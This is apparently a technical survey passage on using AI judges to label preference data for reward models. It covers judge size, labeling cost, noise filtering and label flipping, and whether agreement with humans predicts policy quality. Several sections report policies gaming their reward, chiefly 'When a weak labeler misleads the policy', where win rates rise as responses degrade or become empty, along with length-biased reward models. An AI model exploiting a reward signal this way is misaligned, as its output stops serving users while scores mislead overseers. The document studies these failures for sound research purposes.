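The added variability allowed the AI labels to reproduce the overoptimization seen with human labels, where pushing the policy too far toward high rewards eventually made its responses worse. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt gave qualitatively different results. Training methods also ranked in nearly the same order under the full simulation as they did with human labels and human evaluation, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

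Dubois and colleagues added the noise to make the simulation realistic, not to improve the policy. A developer who wants the best reward model has no reason to reverse labels. But testing a training method on labels from a single consistent judge may lead a developer to underestimate how easily the method overoptimizes on human labels.

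## How much a larger or stronger judge helps

A developer with the money for several judges could spend it on one larger judge instead. Larger judges usually agree with people more often, but the evidence that their labels lead to better policies is weaker. A small model with the right training can sometimes label as well as a much larger one.

### Three sizes of PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues used three sizes of PaLM 2 to label Reddit summaries. They trained one reward model on the largest judge's labels and another on the smallest judge's, then trained a policy against each.

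| Evidence | Large judge | Small judge | Extra-Small judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans | 78.0% | 73.8% | 62.7% |
| Reward model accuracy | 74.2% | not tested | 66.4% |
| Policy quality, wins over baseline | 71% | not tested | 68% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | not tested | 59% |

The largest judge leads the smallest by 15 points in agreement, 8 in reward model accuracy and 3 in wins over the baseline. The 3-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it disappears after the adjustment for length. The two judges may still differ in usefulness, because the unadjusted result is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from zero to about six points. Lee and colleagues report no head-to-head comparison of the policies trained on the two judges' labels.

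The first two rows also come from different sets of pairs. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, but they describe no such filter for the held-out pairs they used to test the reward models. The drop from 78.0% to 74.2% may therefore mean only that the second set was harder.

More surprisingly, the reward model trained on the Extra-Small judge's labels was right more often than the labels themselves (66.4% against 62.7%), even though the reward model probably faced harder pairs. We would expect this if many of the judge's mistakes were random and partly canceled out during training. The judge's strong position bias is a likely source of such mistakes, because averaging over both orders leaves many labels close to 0.5.

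### Trading quality for quantity

A short calculation gives the number of extra labels needed to make up for a judge's random mistakes.

Suppose people slightly prefer summaries that include the poster's question. Among pairs where only one summary includes it, that summary wins a share ½ + δ of the time when every label is correct. A judge that mislabels a random fraction *e* of pairs turns some of these wins into losses and some losses into wins, so the share becomes

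$$\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)(1-e)+\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)e \;=\; \tfrac12+\delta\,(1-2e)$$

The mistakes shrink the lead over one half by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. Over *n* pairs, the share also varies by chance, with a standard error of about 1/(2√*n*) when it is close to one half. For the lead to equal *z* standard errors, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{z^2}{4\,\delta^2\,(1-2e)^2}$$

The number of labels therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The table shows how many pairs it takes for a 55% preference (δ = 0.05) to stand out by two standard errors, treating each PaLM 2 judge's agreement with humans as its accuracy:

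| Labels | Correct | 1/(1 − 2*e*)² | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.0 | 400 |
| Large judge | 78.0% | 3.2 | 1,276 |
| Small judge | 73.8% | 4.4 | 1,765 |
| Extra-Small judge | 62.7% | 15.5 | 6,200 |

The Extra-Small judge needs about five times as many labels as the Large judge, while the Small judge needs only 1.4 times as many. Accuracy matters most near 50%, because the number of labels required grows without limit as accuracy falls toward that level.

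Human labels also contain mistakes, so agreement understates a judge's accuracy. If people mislabel a random fraction *h* of pairs, independently of the judge, then 2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 2*h*). The factor (1 − 2*h*) is the same for every judge, so it cancels in a comparison between two judges. The five-to-one ratio therefore still holds, although the table overstates how many labels each judge needs.

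Lee and colleagues had both judges label the same pairs, so they did not test whether five times as many labels from the Extra-Small judge would have closed the 8-point gap in reward model accuracy.

The calculation fails when the judge's errors are systematic. Suppose people don't care whether a response sounds apologetic, but the judge picks the apologetic one 55% of the time. That rate is two standard errors above 50% after 400 pairs and ten above after 10,000, so extra labels reinforce the mistake in the reward model. A larger judge helps if it doesn't have the same bias.

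### What a label costs

The labeling price is only part of the cost of a new pair, because some model also has to write the responses. If a pair costs *g* to generate and *c* to label, the cost of matching one perfect label is (*g* + *c*)/(1 − 2*e*)². The following prices are invented, but the accuracies are those of the three PaLM 2 judges:

| Judge | Price per label | Cost when pairs already exist | Cost when a new pair costs 0.5 cents |
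|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.0 cents | 3.2 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Small | 0.3 cents | 1.3 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Extra-Small | 0.1 cents | 1.6 cents | 9.3 cents |

The Extra-Small judge is better value than the Large one when the developer already has response pairs to label. If the developer has to generate new pairs, the Extra-Small judge is by far the most expensive option, and would be even if its labels were free. The middle judge is the best value in both cases, though other prices could change that.

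Generating responses can take as much compute as judging them. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer every prompt and a judge grade all the answers, and they estimate that each step took 600 GPU hours.

Labeling with a large commercial model is affordable for a company but can be expensive for a small research group. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's grades for Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, at about $10,000. GPT-4o graded several responses to each of 271,000 prompts, at about 3.7 cents per prompt. But as Lee and colleagues point out, a developer pays for labels only once, so a large judge is easier to afford for labeling than for direct judge reward.

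### Stronger judges and better benchmark scores

Size is a rough guide to a judge's quality when the models come from different families. Melikidze and colleagues tried three judges with the same grading method, and included a trained reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series for comparison. These are their scores on RewardBench 2:

| Labeler | Factuality | Math | Precise instructions | Safety | Average of all six categories |
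|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 78.7 | 71.0 | 34.3 | 84.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.2 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 80.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.1 | 68.9 | 36.9 | 93.1 | 74.4 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 84.4 | 77.0 | 65.6 | 96.7 | 83.9 |

The three judges' averages are within four points of each other, and the smallest beats the 70-billion-parameter one. The largest judge is clearly better on factuality and safety but slightly worse than Qwen3 32B on math. It activates only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation than a model of the same total size that activates all of them.

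The Skywork model scored nearly ten points higher than any of the judges. But when Melikidze and colleagues used its scores to label pairs in early experiments, the policies trained on those labels were significantly worse, so they chose Qwen3 235B. They give no figures or explanation, which leaves the size and cause of the drop unknown. Even so, a developer should at least train a small policy on a labeler's output before choosing that labeler for its benchmark score.

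*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) makes a similar comparison between judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained one judge of each size to reason before choosing between two responses, and another to answer directly. Moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy on RewardBench by 9 to 10 points, while reasoning added only 1 or 2. The larger judges also learned from a wider mix of data, which may explain part of their gain.

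The researchers then had the two reasoning judges and GPT-4o label responses to 80,000 prompts, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on each set of labels. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, measures policy quality:

| Labeler | Labeler's accuracy on RewardBench | Policy's score on Arena-Hard (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 18.3 (16.7–20.0) |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 51.9 (48.9–54.8) |
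| 7B judge | 82.2% | 53.8 (52.1–55.7) |
| 32B judge | 91.2% | 55.4 (52.8–58.1) |

The 7B judge was less accurate than GPT-4o on RewardBench, yet its labels produced a policy at least as good. The intervals for all three trained policies overlap, so their order may be due to chance. Training on any of these labels improved the policy by more than 30 points, about ten times the difference between the best and worst labeler.

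The small judges had learned some of GPT-4o's preferences, because their training data included 80,000 preference labels from GPT-4o, on prompts from the same collection as the labeling test. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer can replace GPT-4o with any 7-billion-parameter model. As with other DPO results, the effect on a reward model is unknown.

### Small labelers trained for the task

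Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tried a far smaller labeler, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. They did not ask it for verdicts. Instead, they divided Anthropic's human-labeled dialogues into two parts and trained the small model with DPO on the human labels in the first part. They then used it to label the second part by computing a score for each response:

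$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>w</sub> is the small model after DPO, π<sub>w</sub><sup>SFT</sup> is the same model before DPO, and β is a constant. The winner is the response whose log-probability DPO raised more, or lowered less.

Tao and Li trained policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these labels, again with DPO, and compared them with policies trained on the original human labels for the same pairs. A large separate reward model gave the first group similar or higher scores. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, the two groups won about equally often.

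One explanation is that the small model learned the general pattern in the human labels without learning their random errors. Tao and Li found that when the model disagreed with the human label, the model's choice was better in nearly half of cases. This suggests that many of the disagreements came from unreliable human labels rather than the model's mistakes.

Labeler size made little difference. OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, all trained on the dataset's human labels, produced almost equally good policies. GPT-4, prompted in the way Lee and colleagues recommend, sometimes did worse than OPT-125M. But GPT-4 had not learned from those labels, so this result mainly shows the value of training a labeler for the task. The policy model in this comparison was OPT-1.3B, which may have been too weak to benefit from better labels.

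Xie and colleagues found a similar advantage from training when they tested Qwen3 judges on rubric criteria. On one dataset, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts from 51.8% to 90.2%, slightly above the 88.8% of an 8-billion-parameter judge without fine-tuning. GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the reference answers used for scoring, so the small judge had learned to imitate the same model it was scored against.

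They also trained probes on the judges' activations and used them as direct judge reward for a policy that answered science questions. Agreement here is macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also graded the policies:

| Judge size | Agreement, written verdicts | Agreement, probe | Policy score, trained with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.3 | 79.3 | 56.2 |
| 1.7B | 44.3 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
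| 4B | 49.6 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| 8B | 60.9 | 86.4 | 50.6 |

The smallest judge's probe agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the largest judge's written verdicts did, so small models seem to represent more about whether a response meets a criterion than they can express in a verdict. Larger judges had better probes, but the largest judge produced the worst policy. The best policy came from the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and it also beat the 59.4 scored by a policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts.

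Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many responses nearly the same extreme score, leaving GRPO little difference to learn from. If so, the decline above 1.7 billion parameters may not carry over to preference labels, where ties do less harm.

The savings are more likely to carry over to labeling. GPT-4o's labels on 500 responses for the probe used in reinforcement learning cost about $2.43. Judging during training took 2.3 hours with the probe, compared with 25 hours with the 8-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts. Total training time fell only from 11.2 to 8.9 hours because much of the judging ran in parallel. In labeling, where judging is a separate step, the saving could be a larger share of the total time.

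### When a weak labeler misleads the policy

A weak labeler can do serious damage when the policy keeps training on its verdicts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how to select pairs for labeling, but it also varies the labeler. At each step, the policy writes new responses, a labeler chooses between them, and DPO updates the policy. Unlike labeling a fixed dataset, this process lets the policy learn to exploit the labeler's weaknesses.

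The table shows results for harmlessness with randomly selected pairs, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the trained policy's win rate over its starting point, judged by the same labeler, and the percentage-point change in its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

| Labeler | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small older reward model | 73.7% / −11.54 | 97.9% / −5.33 | 78.9% / −12.35 |
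| Beaver 7B, a safety reward model | 86.3% / −1.25 | 60.2% / +0.02 | 54.9% / −9.55 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 77.1% / +0.20 | 60.9% / +1.18 | 73.6% / +0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.5% / +0.06 | 85.1% / +0.48 | 68.5% / +0.33 |

When trained with DeBERTa, Qwen3 won almost every comparison, but its benchmark accuracy fell by more than five points. The Llama and Gemma averages combine runs with very different results, because only some of the policies collapsed. When asked what naphthalene does, one collapsed Llama policy responded with a remark about an election. None of the policies trained with Skywork or GPT-5 mini lost accuracy on average.

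The results don't give a minimum safe size. Beaver has 7 billion parameters, and one Gemma policy trained with it ended up writing empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. The task also matters. Llama trained with DeBERTa for helpfulness gained 2.24 points on the benchmarks. A developer who uses a weak labeler should therefore check the policy with a different evaluator, because the win rate measured by the labeler can rise as the responses get worse.

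### Labels without a judge

The cheapest way to label preferences is to use no judge. Geng and colleagues had a small model and an even smaller one from the same family answer each prompt, and always recorded the larger model's response as the winner. Some of these labels are wrong, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. But if the larger model is better on average, the chosen responses are still better on average than the rejected ones.

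Geng and colleagues tested this with the Tülu 3 recipe, keeping its prompts and starting policy. The original recipe collects responses from strong models and has GPT-4o grade them. For each prompt, Geng and colleagues instead paired a response from Qwen2.5 3B with one from Qwen2.5 1.5B and treated the 3B response as preferred, so they didn't need a judge. After DPO, their 8-billion-parameter policy matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

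A policy can improve by learning from responses no better than its own. Geng and colleagues explain that DPO teaches the policy the difference between two responses, whereas ordinary fine-tuning teaches it to imitate the better one. They showed this with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, while training it with the opposite preference lowered the average to 1.1.

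In the same experiment, the policy learned to add far more headings than anything in its training data had, simply because headings separated winners from losers. This suggests a danger in always taking the winner from the same model. Any habit of that model then also separates winners from losers, so the policy may learn to exaggerate it, whether or not it makes responses better.

Melikidze and colleagues tested how well such labels work for reward models. They paired responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, always labeling the 32B response as the winner, and compared training on these pairs with training on judge-labeled pairs drawn at random from 30 models. The table shows gains over the untrained model, in points out of 100. Policy quality is the average score on four benchmarks after DPO, and reward model accuracy is the score on RewardBench 2.

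| Source of prompts | Policy gain, larger model wins / judge labels | Reward model gain, larger model wins / judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 13.7 / 4.6 | 10.0 / 27.8 |
| Skywork | 14.9 / 3.3 | 12.9 / 22.3 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | 14.5 / 4.1 | 15.3 / 26.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 12.4 / 5.2 | 8.5 / 36.0 |

The labels inferred from model size produced much better policies and much worse reward models on all four sets of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward models to a lack of variety in the responses, which all came from two models. A reward model can fit such data by learning to recognize Qwen3 32B's style, which is little help in comparing responses from other models. A policy trained with DPO may improve just by moving toward a strong model's style.

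Even for policies, the advantage depended on the training algorithm. On the UltraFeedback prompts, random pairs with judge labels did better when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO (12.3 points to 9.8 with IPO, and 16.6 to 14.5 with SimPO).

The comparison changes both the pairs and the labels, so it doesn't show how much a judge would have helped. A developer could find out by having a judge label the same Qwen pairs and training a second reward model on those labels.

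## Removing or correcting doubtful labels

Any AI judge will produce some wrong labels. A developer can discard pairs whose verdict changes when the order of the responses is swapped, or on which a panel of judges disagrees. The developer can also drop labels with low confidence, check labels against a trained reward model, and reverse those that look wrong or send them to people for review.

### Confidence and gap filters

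The simplest filter drops every pair on which the judge's confidence is below a cutoff. Suppose a calibrated judge labels 300 pairs and gives its preferred response a probability of 0.55 in 100 of them, 0.75 in another 100 and 0.95 in the rest. If its errors are random, *n* hard labels with an error rate of *e* are worth *n*(1 − 2*e*)² perfect ones, by the earlier formula for trading quality against quantity:

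| Pairs kept | Correct labels | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 75% | 75 |
| The 200 most confident | 85% | 98 |
| The 100 most confident | 95% | 81 |

The first cut is worthwhile even though it discards more correct labels (55) than wrong ones (45). The second removes too many labels. Weighting each label by its confidence, roughly as soft labels do early in training, would be worth 107 perfect labels, more than either cutoff.

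The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the same things from uncertain pairs as from the others. If the uncertain pairs are the only ones where which response is better depends on, say, whether a citation supports a claim, the reward model can't learn to judge this from the rest.

A gap filter uses a trained reward model's scores instead of the judge's confidence. It subtracts the recorded loser's score from the recorded winner's and drops the pairs with the lowest results. A negative result means the reward model scored the recorded loser higher. A mild cutoff therefore removes labels that look wrong, and a stricter one also removes pairs with nearly equal scores.

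Filtering out labels that conflict with a reward model's scores can make systematic errors worse if the model was trained on the same labels. If most labels favor longer responses, a correct label favoring a shorter one looks like a mistake. The filter then removes the examples that could have corrected the bias.

Checking labels against a reward model also breaks cycles of verdicts, because one set of scores can't match every label in a cycle. A developer could instead drop all the pairs in the cycle. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, expect cycles mostly among near ties and subjective questions.

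A model's past verdicts can also be used to check its labels. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model on its own verdicts. For each pair, it averages eight current verdicts, coded as −1 or +1, and adds the average of the labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new label, and a pair whose sum is zero gets no label. Average accuracy on five reward model benchmarks rose by 1.7 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.3 with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.9 and 0.8 for a plain majority vote. Only an exact zero removes a pair, so most of the advantage over majority voting probably comes from using earlier labels.

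### Removing labels or flipping them

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO. The table shows policy quality, measured by the average score from a separate reward model. The first number in each cell is for removing the suspect pairs and the second is for flipping their labels.

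| What identifies a suspect label | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No cleaning) | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Low reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
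| All six reward models disagree | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |

Yeh and Li tried both removing pairs and flipping their labels with five methods, the four above and one that uses a measure of instruction difficulty. Removing pairs beat flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of 20, while flipping did so in only 3. When they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had rejected, they found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and requests for product descriptions without any product data, which flipping the label does little to fix.

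Some of these differences may be due to chance. Requiring all six reward models to disagree with a label removes only some of the pairs that the majority vote removes, so its result should fall between the majority vote and no cleaning. On PKU-SafeRLHF it falls far below both, which suggests results vary a lot between training runs.

The gap filter was also unreliable. Across four cutoffs and four datasets, it did better than no cleaning in only 6 of 16 cases. On UltraFeedback, the score fell steadily from 3.99 to 3.73 as the share of removed pairs rose from 10% to 40%.

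Flipping can still improve on the original labels. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model disagreed with, which made up 25% of the labels for Anthropic's dialogues and 20% of those for Reddit summaries. DPO policies trained on the resulting labels improved more than those trained on the originals. The experiment did not test whether removing the same pairs would have worked better.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

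Liu and colleagues used both treatments on 40 million pairs from public datasets. Their first stage ran for eight rounds and covered up to a million pairs. Language models described each pair, including how objective the choice was and what a good response needed. Human annotators then used these descriptions, along with search engines and AI tools, to label the gold set.

In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on judge-labeled pairs and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair, they then retrieved similar unlabeled pairs. They retrieved eight if the reward model chose the wrong response. If it chose the right response with probability *p*, they retrieved 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is four pairs for *p* = 0.6 and one for *p* = 0.9. The judges then labeled the retrieved pairs, guided by similar gold pairs. Each judge labeled a pair several times, and the researchers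 combined the answers first within each judge and then across judges. The first stage therefore put more effort into hard pairs instead of dropping them.

Human guidance and retrieved examples raised the judges' agreement with the human gold labels from 75% to 93% on objective pairs and from 63% to 84% on subjective ones. People without AI tools matched the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, but this comparison favors the judges because the gold annotators had used such tools.

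The annotators' tools also affected reward model accuracy. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4, while labels from people who followed the full procedure raised it to 74.2. Sending doubtful pairs to people may therefore help little unless they have the tools to check the responses.

The second stage was automated and used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair kept its original label if the gold model agreed with it and either the best model or the judges did too, so the judges only had to examine pairs on which the best model disagreed with the label. A reward model counted as agreeing if it gave the recorded winner a probability above 0.5, however small the margin.

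This left 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues also tried flipping labels among the 14 million they had discarded. To test both decisions, they asked people about random samples of kept and flipped pairs:

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier 8B Skywork model | 69% | 57% |
| Two earlier Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
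| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

If people's answers are correct and the remaining errors are random, 100 flipped labels from the full filter are worth 71 perfect ones. A hundred from the earlier 8B model are worth only 2, because when that model reverses a label, it is wrong almost as often as it is right. Flipping therefore needs a much more accurate filter than most developers have. Liu and colleagues say they did not rigorously check the flipped pairs, so the 92% accuracy figure is uncertain.

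### What the filter contributed

Liu and colleagues added data while they filtered it, so the final score alone does not separate the two effects. They therefore trained reward models on different versions of the same growing collection. These are average benchmark scores after the eighth round, a measure of reward model accuracy:

| Training data | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
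| All pairs, original labels | 72.2 | (same data) |
| Filtered pairs | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered pairs plus flipped pairs | 83.0 | 74.5 |

The unfiltered set is larger than the filtered one, so more data can't explain the filtered set's 6.8-point advantage. In a related test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. The set with flipped labels contains largely the same pairs as the unfiltered set, so the 10.8-point difference between them comes closest to separating the effect of better labels from the effect of dataset size.

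The researchers filtered with the judges and the best reward model without giving the judges any human-labeled examples. Flipping labels then added only 0.3 points, and it had slightly lowered the score at seven of the nine measurements, counting the start. In a separate first-round test, filtering by judges alone added just 0.1 points. The filtered set was smaller, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

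The final 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on flipped pairs as well as kept ones, averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks. An ensemble of all the judges averaged 86.0, and a version of the reward model trained only on the 26 million kept pairs scored about the same, at 85.7. The ensemble still beat both versions on two benchmarks of objective correctness, including JudgeBench, where it scored 87.8 and the better version scored 83.4.

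Llama 3.1 8B also became a better policy, averaging 40.9 on four benchmarks when trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward model from the 26-million-pair set, compared with 31.6 when trained with an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size. The two reward models had different training data, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the filter.

### Comparing with a random subset of the same size

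Every filter of this kind can discard correct labels, because models are unsure about pairs that are hard to judge as well as pairs with wrong labels. *RLTHF* describes the two kinds of pairs as intertwined in the distribution of reward model scores, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pairs they discarded were correct and useful. Removing both kinds can give a reward model cleaner labels but fewer close comparisons to train on.

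Filtering also shrinks the dataset, which can lower accuracy, or raise it if the original training run was too long. Comparing a filtered dataset with the full one therefore does not separate the effect of having less data from the benefit of choosing the right pairs.

The remedy is to train a third reward model on a random subset of the same size as the filtered one. The difference in performance between the models trained on the filtered and random subsets measures the value of the selection, and the difference between the models trained on the random subset and the full dataset measures the effect of size. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) likewise keeps the number of pairs fixed when it tests how noisy labels affect reward models.

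*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports this control on human labels from seven countries. The researchers wanted reward models that reflect each country's preferences, so they started from a general reward model and favored pairs on which it disagreed with local annotators. All three versions below also gave a pair less weight the more strongly the general model contradicted its label.

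| Training data | Share of pairs | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (General reward model, no further training) | – | 58.6% |
| All pairs | 100% | 61.1% |
| Random subset, average of three draws | 58% | 60.3% |
| Filtered subset | 58% | 63.7% |

The filter seems to add 2.6 points when compared with the full dataset, but it adds 3.5 when compared with the random subset, because shrinking the dataset by itself lowers the result by 0.9. The filtered subset beat the random one in six of the seven countries, but Chile and Mexico account for more than half of the average gain.

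This filter does the opposite of a noise filter, which would remove labels that disagree with a trusted reward model. The experiment therefore shows how to run the control, but it does not show that noise filters would outperform a random subset of equal size. The comparisons above from Liu and colleagues and from Yeh and Li do not include this control.

The same study contains the clearest case of a filter harming a reward model. When Oh and colleagues filtered the data without reducing the weight of strongly contradicted labels, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 46.9%, and from 62.9% to 39.1% with a larger starting model. Both filtered models did worse than guessing, although the researchers call the first result "slightly worse" performance.

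This most likely happened because nearly all of the remaining pairs contradicted the starting model, so training taught it to reverse its preferences in general. The smaller model's accuracy on test pairs where the general model disagreed with people was 63.0%, compared with 27.4% when it was trained on all pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs must have fallen sharply. A noise filter carries the opposite risk. If it keeps only pairs that agree with an existing reward model, the new model may learn little more than to copy the existing one, including its mistakes.

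### Labeling around known weaknesses

Sun and colleagues measured their judges' weaknesses before designing a procedure to label computer-operating agents' runs as successes or failures. The resulting dataset, OS-Shepherd-100K, contains no new human labels, because labeling and checking the 1,019 runs in their benchmark had already taken about 800 hours of human work.

| Measured weakness | Labeling choice |
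|---|---|
| Judges accept incomplete tasks as successes, which accounts for two-thirds of their errors | Collect extra failed runs, and keep a label only if none of the strongest judges dissents |
| Judges make the same mistakes, so a vote of the top three gains only about a point over the best one | Use agreement to select runs, not to settle disputed ones |
| Changing which screenshots a judge sees reverses 5% to 7% of verdicts | Vary the judges and the screenshots |
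| Verdicts rest mainly on the agent's written record, and removing it reverses 22.7% of them | Keep the full record, and train on the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict |

The researchers collected about 322,000 verdicts and kept only runs with near-unanimous agreement, about 85% of the total. For each kept run, they normally stored the reasoning of one strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If its verdict differed from the final label, they instead stored the reasoning of a judge that agreed with the label.

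Filtering labels by agreement can't remove leniency that all the judges share. It also removes the ambiguous runs, from which a new judge might learn the most. A second training stage partly makes up for this by concentrating on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. On these runs, the newly trained judge's most probable answer was wrong, but some of its randomly sampled answers were right. The labels for these runs also came from the judges' agreement, so this stage can't correct an error that all the judges made.

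Training on this data raised a 9-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels from 76.7% to 86.1%. The judge caught 86.0% of failed runs, up from 59.9%, but recognized only 86.6% of successful runs, down from 98.9%. Sun and colleagues compare this judge with the same model before the training. Training another judge on an equally large random sample of the judged runs would show how much the agreement filter contributed.

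## Does agreement with humans predict a better reward model?

Most comparisons of prompts, rationales, panels and judge sizes measure agreement with humans. These comparisons are useful for training only if higher agreement leads to a more accurate reward model, and a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. Few researchers have tested either link, and neither holds reliably.

### One pair of prompts, two reversals

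Lee and colleagues tested how changing the prompt affects both the labels and the resulting policy. They labeled the same Reddit summaries with the short prompt and with the detailed prompt that asks for a rationale, then trained a reward model and a policy on each set of labels.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
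| Policy quality, wins over baseline | 63% | 67% |
| Policy quality, head to head | 41% | 59% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 45% | 55% |

The prompt whose labels agreed more with humans produced a less accurate reward model but a better policy.

Comparing two policies can't prove much, though. Even if agreement had nothing to do with policy quality, the policy trained on the higher-agreement labels would be the better one half the time. The 59% is statistically significant, so people did prefer that policy's summaries, but another training run on the same labels might have produced a different policy. In the main experiment, which also used labels from the detailed prompt, the policy beat the baseline 71% of the time instead of 67%. That four-point difference, whether from a new training run or a new round of human ratings, is as large as the difference between the two prompts. Lee and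 colleagues call for more experiments before anyone generalizes.

Their comparison of human and AI labels raises the same doubt about reward model accuracy:

| Task | Reward model accuracy, human / judge labels | Policy quality, human / judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% / 74.2% | 73% / 71% wins over baseline |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% / 67.8% | 64% / 63% wins over baseline |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% / 69.7% | 76% / 88% harmless responses |

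Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on every task, but they didn't produce a clearly better policy on any task. The accuracy gap was largest on helpfulness, at eight points, yet the two policies performed almost equally well there. On harmlessness, the policy trained with AI labels was better. Part of the accuracy gap is probably due to the human training labels and the test labels coming from the same source.

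### Two judges with the same agreement

Agreement rates count random and systematic mistakes alike. For example, two judges might label pairs in which one response is clearly better, and the better response is longer half the time. One judge labels 80% of pairs correctly regardless of length. The other favors longer responses, so it is right in 95% of pairs when the better response is longer and 65% when it is shorter, and its overall agreement with humans is also 80%.

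Suppose the reward model can detect only quality and length. It raises the better response's score by *a* and the longer response's score by *b*. Fitting the second judge's labels requires σ(*a* + *b*) = 0.95 and σ(*a* − *b*) = 0.65, which gives *a* = 1.78 and *b* = 1.16.

| | Random errors | Favors length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans | 80% | 80% |
| Score gap for being better | 1.39 | 1.78 |
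| Score gap for being longer | 0 | 1.16 |
| Reward model accuracy | 100% | 100% |

Both reward models pick the better response every time, because quality outweighs length even in the biased one. Measuring reward model accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the length bias either. The bias appears only when a policy trains against the scores, and length is also easier to add than quality. With a drift penalty of λ = 0.5, the best policy under the biased reward model multiplies the odds of writing the longer of two equally good responses by about ten, while those odds stay the same under the other reward model.

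A developer can expose this bias by calculating agreement separately for pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, but this method only finds biases the developer thinks to check for.

Human labels can also contain systematic errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that averaging does not remove a persistent shift in annotators' judgments, even when the annotators work independently. They suspect that stressful working conditions cause such shifts but have not yet tested this. A judge that reproduced the shift would agree more with the human labels and pass the error on to the reward model.

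### What random swaps do to a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on Anthropic's human-labeled dialogues after swapping the winner and loser in up to half of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. The average gap between the winner's and loser's scores shrank much faster, halving with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

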